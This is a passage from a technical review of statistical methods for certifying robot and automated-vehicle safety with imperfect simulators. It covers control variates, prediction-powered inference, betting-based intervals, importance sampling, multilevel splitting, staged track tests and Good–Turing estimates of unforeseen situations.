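In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on real driving data at the chip-maker NVIDIA. They rebuilt 138 real drives through junctions in simulation from sensor recordings, then added 781 simulated drives with no real counterpart. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 drives, almost six times as many. On curvy roads,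 with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulated drives, the variance of the estimate for the same measurement fell by 69.5%.

The number of simulated drives was the main limit on the saving at junctions. Even with a perfect simulator, the 138 pairs could not have given a more precise estimate than 919 real drives, because the developers had simulated only 919 situations in total. With unlimited simulated drives, a correlation of 0.995 would cut the variance about a hundredfold.

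In another experiment, Luo and colleagues measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the variance of their estimate barely changed. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used up 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance was only about 6% lower than if they had averaged all 200 real results.

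### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine-learning predictions. In robot testing, the real trials are the measurements and the simulated trials are the predictions. The estimate is

average simulated outcome in N extra situations + average of (real − simulated) outcome in n pairs.

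The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*, corrects the simulator's bias. Rearranging the formula gives the control-variate estimate with β fixed at 1.

For example, suppose a simulated robot fails in 6% of 10,000 extra situations. In 200 pairs, the real robot fails 20 times (10%) and the simulated one 14 times (7%). The simulator is too optimistic by about three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%. This is slightly below the 10% seen in the real trials because the 200 paired situations were probably a little harder than usual, since the simulated robot failed in 7% of them but only 6% of the extra ones. If the simulated robot had never failed, the correction would have been 10 points, and the estimate would have been the plain real failure rate of 10%.

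The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the simulated outcomes/N).

A developer can make the uncertainty from the simulations as small as desired by running more of them. The uncertainty from the differences between real and simulated outcomes shrinks only with more paired trials, so the method saves real trials only if those differences vary less than the real outcomes do.

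*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent check of the method, found that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. It also found that treating predictions as real data gave valid results only under very strong assumptions, such as a prediction model that matches the true relationship exactly.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference, to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated trials, they used up to 2,100 objects from an existing library. They scored each trial from 0, for failing to grasp the object, to 1, for completing the task.

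Researchers tested two robot control programs, each with 60 pairs of real and simulated trials. They had trained one program only to put a tomato on a plate, and tested how well it handled other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for its average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for that precision. For the other program, a general-purpose model called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was more than 20%.

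These savings are smaller than the variances suggest. For the tomato program, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which in a large sample would nearly halve the number of real trials. SureSim saves less because its guarantee holds even for small samples, which requires wider intervals. Adding simulated trials narrowed the intervals only to a width set by the 60 pairs, even when the researchers reused their library objects to reach 50,000 simulated trials.

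SureSim saved no real trials in the test where real failures were rarest. The researchers had removed the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, after which the robot almost always succeeded, with an average score of 0.983. The simulated average was 0.93, but the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, so the simulated failures gave no clue to which real trials would fail. The differences between paired scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 of the real scores, and the correction therefore added more noise than the simulated trials removed.

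### Where the extra situations come from

The simulator's bias cancels only if the paired and extra situations come from the same operational profile. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the test with all four starting positions, π₀ averaged a simulated score of 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The library objects may therefore have been harder to handle. If so, the method would correct for some of that difference as if it were good luck in the real sample, and lower its estimate too far.

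Pairing is also difficult in practice, because a tester has to know where everything was in a real trial to repeat it in simulation. For a robot stacking blocks, that can require a motion-tracking system. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a network to predict the real outcome from whatever the tester can observe beforehand, such as a photograph of the blocks. The training data can come from simulations, older versions of the system or tests in another country. The prediction then replaces the simulated outcome in the formula, and the real trials correct its bias as before.

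The largest saving came in an experiment on six successive versions of driving software, with a detailed simulator standing in for reality. The researchers had 200 results for the newest version and 1,000 for each of the five older ones, and the variance fell by 38.4%, equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many trials. When they used American test results to help evaluate the software on recordings from Germany, the variance fell by 15–20%. The final estimate still needed real outcomes and extra situations from Germany, because data from elsewhere could improve the predictions but could not be used to measure how often each situation arises in Germany.

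### Betting against a failure rate

Intervals for these estimates often depend on a variance that the tester must estimate from the pairs. With few pairs, that estimate can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found this when testing the *Sim2Val* method on artificial data with a known average. As they added simulated results, the intervals began to miss the true average more often than the stated confidence allowed. SureSim avoids this problem by computing its intervals with a betting method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

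The tester picks a candidate failure probability, μ, and plays a game that would be fair if μ were the true value. The tester starts with one unit of money. Before each real trial the tester chooses a stake, λ, and after the trial the money changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ)),

where y is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it passed. A negative stake is a bet that the system fails less often than μ.

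Suppose the candidate failure probability is 10% and the stake is always −1. Each pass multiplies the tester's money by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true failure probability is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. If the true probability is 1%, the average multiplier is 1.09 and the money tends to grow. 32 passes in a row turn 1 unit into more than 20.

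In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%, so a tester who reaches 20 units can rule out the candidate at 95% confidence. The tester plays a separate game against every candidate at once, and the candidates not ruled out form the interval. The interval remains valid even if the tester checks the results after every trial and stops at any point. With the rule of three, the tester has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance.

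Chen and Weng's *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* uses simulators to choose the stakes and does not require paired trials. The tester starts with a collection of simulators, each supplying an average result and a variance. As real results come in, the method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted them well, and it sets the next stake from the weighted predictions. Only real outcomes change the wealth. A bad simulator leads to poor bets, so the wealth grows slowly and the interval stays wide, but the game remains fair and the stated confidence correct.

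Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on three robots: a humanoid following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm locating small targets, and a four-legged robot recovering after a pendulum hit it. On average, the intervals, which they call certificates, were 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods. With 30 trials or fewer they were about 32% narrower, and with 10 or fewer, about 10%. In large samples, halving an interval's width ordinarily takes about four times as many trials.

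However, the average leaves out SureSim, which could be used only in the humanoid test, and it includes comparisons with classical formulas that use no simulation. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the researchers had no matching simulator and used a bank of artificial probability distributions instead. Much of the improvement in those tests must therefore have come from starting with a broad set of reasonable guesses about the mean and variance, without a model of the robot.

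### Assuming a limit on the gap

The method of Vincent and colleagues needs no real trials, but it assumes that the real and simulated failure probabilities differ by at most a margin α. They tested it both when this assumption was true and when it was false, using two versions of a simulated walking robot, one of which stood in for the real robot. They varied the randomness in the robot's starting position and calculated limits with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The limits held at the stated confidence whenever the true gap was no larger than α, but the method does not guarantee this for larger gaps.

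Control variates, prediction-powered inference and betting don't need α, because the real trials show how far off the simulator is. However, the strength of their conclusions depends on the number and outcomes of those trials.

### What happens when failures are rare

The distance between two cars is informative on every drive, but almost every drive ends without a crash. If only crashes are recorded, the few drives that have one are the only evidence of whether the simulator can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

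Suppose the real system fails with probability p and the simulated one with probability q. Let s be the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and v the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. Both systems then fail together with probability sp, which is the same as vq. The covariance between the two outcomes is sp − pq, and their variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). If p and q are both very small, these are close to sp, p and q, so

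ρ² ≈ (sp)²/(pq) = s × (sp/q) = s·v.

Even with unlimited simulated runs, then, control variates can reduce the variance only to a fraction 1 − s·v of what it was:

| Real failures reproduced (s) | Simulated failures that are real (v) | Remaining variance (1 − s·v) | Reduction in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.02 | about 50 times |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 | about 5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | about 1.3 times |
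| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | about 1.1 times |

False alarms matter as much here as missed failures. A simulator that is deliberately harsher than reality might reproduce every real failure, but if only one in ten of its failures is real, it saves only 10% of the trials. It is safe to use, by the missed-failure inequality, but it predicts poorly which real trials will fail.

Prediction-powered inference with β fixed at 1 does worse. The variance of the differences is about p(1 + s/v − 2s), which is smaller than p only if v is above one half. So if most simulated failures are false alarms, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone. With s at 0.9 and v at 0.1, the variance would be about eight times p. Control variates avoid this by setting β close to v, so in this example each simulated failure counts as only a tenth of a real one.

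High values of v are also harder to reach as the system gets safer. Suppose the real system fails once in a million uses and the simulator reproduces 90% of those failures. For 90% of the simulated failures to be real, the simulator can raise a false alarm only about once in ten million uses. If it raises one in every 100,000 uses, v drops to about 8%, although that rate would look excellent in almost any ordinary comparison.

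When failures are common, pairing saves enough real trials to be worthwhile. A developer who wants to measure a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point needs about 1,800 real trials. If s and v are both 90% and there are plenty of simulated runs, about 360 pairs would be enough. Those pairs would include around 18 real failures, enough to give a rough idea of how well the simulator reproduces them.

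The same simulator helps much less when the failure probability is one in a million. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in a single time step between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and notes that even extremely large datasets yield noisy estimates. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 20% takes about 96 million real trials. A roughly fivefold saving brings this down to about 18 million, which is still six times the three million failure-free trials needed to certify that the probability is no higher than 10⁻⁶. The saving does not carry over to certification, which is an easier task than accurate estimation.

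### When no real trial fails

A developer trying to certify a very safe system hopes to see no real failures, and with 10,000 pairs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, there are none 99% of the time. The pairs then contain no information about s, because the simulator had no real failures to reproduce. The correlation is also undefined, because the real outcomes never varied. If the simulated runs have no failures either, the usual formulas give a margin of error of zero, a flaw they share with Risk Estimation Fidelity.

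The betting method still gives a sensible answer, and it shows exactly how much a simulator can contribute. The tester must never be able to lose more than everything, so the strongest permitted bet on a pass is λ = −1/(1 − μ). When the system passes, y is 0, and the wealth is multiplied by at most

1 + μ/(1 − μ) = 1/(1 − μ).

After n passes, the wealth against the candidate μ can't exceed (1 − μ)⁻ⁿ. To rule out μ at 95% confidence, the tester needs 20 units, so

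(1 − μ)⁻ⁿ ≥ 20, which is the same as (1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Even if the tester has a perfect simulator and makes the strongest bet on every trial, the lowest limit they can certify is about 3/n, the same as under the rule of three.

If the true failure probability were μ, the system would still pass all n trials with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, and a fair bet on an event can't pay more than one divided by the event's probability. A simulator can help the tester choose the best bet, but it can't raise that maximum. For SureSim, applying the same argument to the differences between real and simulated outcomes, which can range from −1 to 1, again gives a limit no lower than about 3/n.

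A good simulator can still bring a cautious tester closer to that floor. A tester who spreads the bets, or starts with small stakes in case the system is unreliable, needs more than 3/μ clean trials to rule out a failure rate of μ. But a tester who expects no failures can place the strongest bet from the start without a simulator.

*Sim2Val* estimates average performance, which Luo and colleagues describe as only one part of validating a system. They say that measuring the tail and targeting known failure modes are also critical but outside the scope of their work. They also point out that real test data often come disproportionately from interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the assumption that trials follow the operational profile. They suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose dangerous situations and then correct for that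 choice.

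## Testing dangerous situations more often than they occur

When testers observe a system in normal use, almost every trial is uneventful. A car might meet a dangerous cut-in, where another vehicle swerves into the gap just ahead, only once in 100,000 miles. On a test track, testers can stage two dozen dangerous situations for the same car in an afternoon. If they know how often each situation arises in normal use, they can use the track results to estimate the probability of failure in operation.

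Staging dangerous situations in real trials reduces the number of trials that a certificate needs. The same approach works in simulation, but there it mainly reduces the amount of computing.

### Exposure and conditional failure

For a car to hit a vehicle that cuts in, the cut-in has to happen and the car has to respond badly. The *exposure*, e, is how often a situation arises, for example per mile. The *conditional failure probability*, c, is the chance that the system fails once it is in that situation. With several dangerous situations, the failure probability per mile is the sum

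p = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + e₃c₃ + … = Σ eᵢcᵢ.

Both factors are much larger than their product, so both are easier to measure. Suppose a developer wants to certify that a car hits vehicles cutting in no more than once in 10 million miles, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per mile:

| What the developer has to show | Limit | Evidence needed | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per mile, measured directly | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million miles without a collision | The system |
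| Dangerous cut-ins per mile (exposure) | 10⁻⁵ | About 10 million miles, with about 100 cut-ins | Anyone |
| Collisions per cut-in (conditional failure) | 10⁻² | About 300 staged runs without a collision | The system |

Human drivers can supply the 10 million miles, because the miles are needed only to measure how often other vehicles cut in. Recordings on that scale already exist. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used a database covering 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

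The numbers in the table are slightly optimistic, because 100 cut-ins give only an estimate of the exposure and both limits have to hold at once. At 97.5% confidence, the exposure could be as high as 1.22 × 10⁻⁵. To have 95% confidence in the product of the two limits, the developer would need about 450 clean staged runs instead of 300, which is still far less driving than 30 million miles.

More generally, suppose the dangerous situations have a combined exposure of E, and the developer stages them in the proportions in which they occur. To certify a limit of p, the developer then needs about 3E/p clean staged runs, compared with 3/p miles of ordinary driving. The developer needs fewer runs when the situations are rarer.

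### When the multiplication is valid

The staged runs have to represent the real situation, including its worst versions. Suppose the track team always stages cut-ins with a moderate gap, but one in twenty real cut-ins is much tighter, and the car fails in half of those. The car then fails in at least 2.5% of real cut-ins, yet it might pass all 300 staged runs. The team can avoid this by drawing the gaps and speeds at random from recorded cut-ins, if its equipment can reproduce them.

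The developer also has to measure exposure with the system driving, unless exposure is independent of the system's behaviour. A cautious car that leaves a long gap may invite more cut-ins than a human driver would. If it meets twice as many, its risk is twice the estimate based on human driving. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), which describes a model of urban traffic, warns that people might drive differently around an automated vehicle. A developer with cars already on the road can check the cut-in rate in relatively few miles, since a million miles should contain about ten cut-ins even if it contains no collisions.

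The limits for all the situations add up. If ten situations each have an exposure of 10⁻⁵ and the total limit is 10⁻⁷, each can contribute only 10⁻⁸. Testing them separately takes 3,000 clean runs each, or 30,000 in total, and more if all ten limits are to hold together with 95% confidence. Mixing them at random in their true proportions takes only 3,000 clean runs for the total, because their combined exposure is 10⁻⁴, but those runs give less evidence about any one situation. The sum leaves out any situation missing from the list, however dangerous it is.

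### Importance sampling

Once testers have made dangerous situations more common, the share of runs that fail is no longer the failure probability in operation. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If a situation x has probability P(x) in operation and q(x) in the test, its weight is w(x) = P(x)/q(x), and the estimate from n runs is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. A situation that appears in the test 1,000 times too often has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is correct on average. The test must give every situation in which the system could fail some chance of appearing.

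Suppose a cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of cut-ins and never otherwise, so p is 10⁻⁶. A tester needs about 100 failures to measure p to within 20%, which takes about 100 million ordinary trips. Instead, the tester runs 20,000 trips and puts a cut-in into half of them. Each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of the 10,000 cut-ins end in failure, so the estimate is

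100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The tester has reached about the same precision with 5,000 times fewer runs.

The weights are correct only if the assumed frequencies are correct. If cut-ins really happen on one trip in 1,000, the correct weight is 0.002 and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. By understating the frequency of cut-ins tenfold, the tester has also understated the risk tenfold. The tester could not detect this mistake from the 20,000 runs, because their results don't depend on how often cut-ins happen on real trips. More runs would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

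### When the sampler misses a failure region

A tester who knows every frequency correctly can also get a wrong answer by testing the wrong situations more often. Suppose the car in the example has a second weakness. On one trip in 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus, and the car fails in 5% of these cases. The true failure probability is now 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the tester doesn't know about this weakness and still puts extra cut-ins into half the runs.

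The other 10,000 runs are ordinary trips, with about one pedestrian among them. There is a 95% chance that the car never fails in this way during the test, in which case the tester reports 10⁻⁶, give or take 20%. If the failure occurs, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴. The average over many repetitions of the test would be correct, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure either six times too low or about 17 times too high, and the small margin of error on the low figure makes it look reliable.

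Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a sampler can underestimate the failure probability without the usual variance check detecting it, even in a very simple case. In their case, a single quantity X follows a normal distribution and the system fails if X is very high or very low, but the sampler aims only at the high values. For example, if X follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails above 4 or below −3, the true failure probability is 0.00138. A sampler centred on 4 has about a one in a trillion chance of drawing a value below −3 on any run, so its estimate settles at about 0.00003, some 44 times too low.

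### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows roughly where the failures are. *Multilevel splitting*, which goes back to work on particle physics in 1951, approaches them in stages. Let D be the smallest distance between the tested car and anything else during a simulated drive. The tester chooses a series of shrinking distances, d₁ > d₂ > … > d_K, the last of which counts as a failure. Then

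P(D < d_K) = P(D < d₁) × P(D < d₂ | D < d₁) × … × P(D < d_K | D < d_{K−1}).

Each factor on the right is the chance that a drive that was already fairly close came even closer, and the tester can make each chance as high as desired.

For example, the tester runs 1,000 simulated drives and keeps the 100 that came closest to a collision. The least close of these sets the first level. The program copies the 100 drives until there are 1,000 again, varies the copies at random, and discards any variation that falls short of that level. The tester then keeps the closest 100 of the new set, which sets the next level, and the process repeats. If the sixth level is a collision, the estimated probability of a collision per drive is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With independent runs at each level, these 6,000 or so drives give a typical error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million drives for the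 same precision. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the saving is smaller.

Splitting continues until the simulated car fails, whereas extreme value methods extrapolate from near misses. But splitting needs a measure that rises as the car gets closer to failing. If a camera network abruptly stops detecting a pedestrian, there may be no way to tell which of the preceding drives were close to failing.

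In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) compared splitting with importance sampling on a simulated motorway lane change. Random errors in detecting other vehicles could make the car break one of four traffic rules. The importance sampler was a neural network that learned to generate dangerous errors over ten rounds of 250 runs, and the splitting method started from 250 runs. The reference values came from 100,000 plain simulations:

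| Rule | Reference | Learned importance sampler | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the rule about holding up traffic, the learned sampler found more failures each round, but its estimate of the failure probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest it had concentrated on a few very unlikely failures and neglected the common ones. A certifier who saw only the final estimate would have concluded that the car almost never broke this rule. Splitting did much better, but its estimate for the rarest violation was seven times too high and varied widely between repetitions.

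### Speed-ups in simulation

The best-known speed-up factors for automated driving date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers obtained them entirely in simulation.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in Emeryville, California, with a test car and five other vehicles. They trained the other simulated drivers on public videos of traffic on the same road. They used the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that repeatedly shifts the test towards the most dangerous runs so far. In the resulting simulations, the other vehicles boxed in the test car, and those behind it started 20% faster. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

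O'Kelly and colleagues also reported a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing. Much of this larger factor comes from running the simulator up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. They didn't test whether a real car got into danger as often as the simulated one, and they note that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate.

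A year later, members of the same team evaluated OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from the American company Comma AI. It was then on more than 4,500 cars and had driven over 10 million miles. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) connected its software to a simulator and ran ten-second motorway scenes with five other vehicles and varying weather. They counted a run as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. They used splitting to find failures, then trained a second program to generate more like them. Together, the two methods needed about one-hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling to reach the same precision.

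The estimated failure rate was one in 10,000 scenes, or about one every 1,250 miles. Many of the failures happened in heavy rain or when low sun blinded the camera. In one, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that warning poorly and accelerated into the car.

At that rate, OpenPilot would have had about 8,000 such failures in its 10 million miles, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. This is possible because human drivers supervise OpenPilot and can take over. Most of the cars also had radar, which the simulator could not model, so some simulated crashes might not have happened on the road. The only real-world data available for comparison were on how often human drivers took over from automated systems, and companies define those takeovers differently.

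In importance sampling, the weight of a drive is a product of ratios, one for each choice that the sampler altered. Long drives with many vehicles can involve thousands of altered choices, which makes the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues addressed this by altering very few choices. For each vehicle near the test car, their program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make each possible move by the chance that the move would cause a crash, then adds the products. It makes only the vehicle with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous, and only when a crash is possible. The program intervened in fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' moves.

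The researchers tested two driving programs, one built from standard traffic models and one trained by trial and error. For the program built from traffic models, the number of simulated 400-metre drives needed for a given precision fell from 43.9 million to 87,400, a factor of about 500. For the trained program, it fell from 141 million to 23,200, a factor of about 6,000. The simulated speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched data from real motorways in dry, daylight conditions. But the test cars were simple simulations, and the method did not test perception.

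Acceleration reduces only the number of simulated runs needed to measure the simulated failure probability. By the missed-failure inequality, the developer still needs as many paired trials as before. On a 500-core computing cluster, plain simulation took Feng and colleagues 19 hours for one program and 65 hours for the other, while the accelerated version took a few minutes or less. This speedup is very useful for a developer who wants to test a new release every day or whose simulator has to render detailed camera images.

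### Guarantees against a missed region

Since 2021, researchers have tried to protect importance sampling against failure regions that the sampler misses. Arief and colleagues do this by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. Their method runs a set of tests, uses the safe results to rule out some of the possible conditions, and treats all the remaining conditions as failures. It then estimates the probability of those remaining conditions with a sampler that targets every part of the region they form. With too few tests, the resulting upper limit is loose but still valid.

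Ruling out parts of the space requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if the system fails in some conditions, it also fails in any conditions that are more extreme in every respect. If a car crashes at 50 mph in moderate rain, it must also crash at 60 mph in heavy rain. A safe run at 60 mph in heavy rain then shows that the car is also safe at any lower speed in lighter rain. The assumption is plausible for braking distances but less so for a car's interactions with a pedestrian, because a pedestrian who crosses slightly later can turn a collision into a safe pass. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* plots simulated results against the pedestrian's timing and movement and finds no simple relation between these settings and collisions.

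The most recent guarantee doesn't need this assumption. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the test runs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from normal operation. Because part of the test always follows normal operation, no run can have a weight above W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability after N runs is then at most

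Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the weighted failure rate and V is the variance of the weighted results. This limit holds for any finite number of runs, even if the targeted region is in the wrong place. Earlier importance-sampling estimates usually came with error margins that are accurate only in large samples.

The method was tested on a simulated cruise-control system and a simulated drone. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure probability. Ordinary sampling gave 1.43%, and the true value was about 1.37%. Both systems failed roughly once in a hundred runs, which is far too often for a certifier to call rare.

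At much lower failure rates, the last term of the formula becomes the obstacle. With half the runs targeted and 95% confidence, it is about 17/N. Even if the other two terms are zero, certifying a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about 17 million runs, almost six times as many as the rule of three requires. A sharper formula could reduce this, but not below about six million runs. Only the ordinary runs can find a failure region that the targeted runs never reach, and when half the runs are ordinary, it takes about six million in total to rule out such a region whose probability is 10⁻⁶.

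The 5,000-fold saving in the cut-in example therefore depends on knowing that the car has no other weakness. Without that knowledge, importance sampling needs at least as many runs as plain testing to certify the same limit. Developers can do millions of extra runs in simulation, but rarely on a road. The guarantee also depends on an accurate simulator and the right description of normal operation, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* acknowledges. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, employs one of the researchers.

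### Real cars in staged situations

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials by showing testers which situations are worth staging. The clearest early demonstration is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from 2020. The researchers built a digital copy of a test track in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated versions were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

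They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the real track, with a dummy pedestrian on a motorized platform:

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe versions nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. Choosing at random from the 1,294 versions would rarely have picked one that was unsafe in simulation, so the simulator was good at finding faults.

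As evidence about the overall failure rate, the 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because 98% of the versions were safe in simulation. If the track results applied to all of them, the real share of unsafe versions would be

0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 ≈ 0.078.

That is about four times the simulated share, and 84% of it comes from versions that the simulated car passed. The true figure could be very different, because the team deliberately chose some safe versions close to unsafe ones and because one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. But the calculation shows why testers need to stage a good number of situations that look safe in simulation, as well as those that the simulated car failed, for the same reason that Dietrich's method keeps some ordinary runs.

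The track results also varied from run to run, with minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres across five attempts at one version. When the researchers fed the recorded track conditions back into the simulator, the largest differences between the real and simulated paths were still around 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Both the simulator and the driving software, a January 2019 version of the open-source Apollo system, are now old, so the agreement rates illustrate the method better than they measure current simulators.

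Staging is also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 300 clean runs in the cut-in example would take 12 half-days, plus setup, for a single situation. The equipment also limits what testers can reproduce. The dummy's platform couldn't start automatically when the car reached a given distance, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. The team left out some unsafe versions of the scenario that would have been hard to stage.

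Adding simulated traffic to a real track removes some of these limits. In 2023, the Michigan group behind the 2021 motorway study put a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks and used augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles. A neural network controlled when those vehicles did something dangerous. The researchers trained it on simulated driving with the uneventful moments removed. They reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

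Because a real car did the driving, this kind of speed-up can save real test miles as well as computing time. It tests the car's real steering, braking and computer timing in encounters too dangerous to stage with people. But simulated vehicles don't reflect light or laser pulses, so the car's sensors can't detect them on their own. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the car would detect real vehicles. The weights also depend on a model of how often human drivers make each dangerous move.

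The group has also worked on that model. The checks in the 2021 study covered ordinary speeds and gaps, whereas *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports simulated traffic that also reproduces real rates, types and severities of crashes. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, collects data for its simulations from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, and has planned to let outside researchers run mixed tests remotely. The sensors can measure exposure at those intersections without the tested car driving there, but they can't show how other drivers would react to it.

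## What simulators leave out

Every method so far starts from a description of the situations a system will meet, such as a list of dangerous encounters, a model of traffic or a set of recordings. A simulator built from that description can get a situation wrong in three ways. For example, it may never produce a mattress lying on a motorway. It may produce one once every million trips when drivers meet one once every 100,000. Or it may produce mattresses at the right rate but draw them so clearly that the simulated car always brakes, while the real car misclassifies a grey mattress as a shadow.

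A simulation can get the sum Σ eᵢcᵢ wrong in three ways, and running it for longer corrects none of them. If it omits a situation, the sum lacks a term. If it includes the situation at the wrong frequency, the exposure eᵢ is wrong. If the simulated car reacts differently from the real one, the conditional failure probability cᵢ is wrong.

### Estimating how much is missing

Testers can estimate how often the system will meet a situation they haven't thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

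Suppose a fleet records a million trips, and analysts sort them into kinds according to the most unusual thing that happened. Forty kinds turn up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next trip is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of observations:

40 / 1,000,000 = 0.00004, or one trip in 25,000.

This is because 40 of the million trips were each the only one of their kind. If any one of the million had come last, it would have been new only if it was one of those 40. The next real trip is in almost the same position, so the chance that it will be new is about 40 in a million.

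One trip in 25,000 is 40 times a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If the system failed in just one in 40 of these new situations, those failures would use up the whole permitted probability.

The estimate can also be too low by chance, so a certifier needs an upper limit. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, quote one that holds for any mixture of kinds. It adds

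(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

to the estimate, where n is the number of observations and 1 − δ is the confidence. For a million trips and 95% confidence, the addition is about 0.005. The limit is therefore roughly 0.5%, more than 100 times the estimate.

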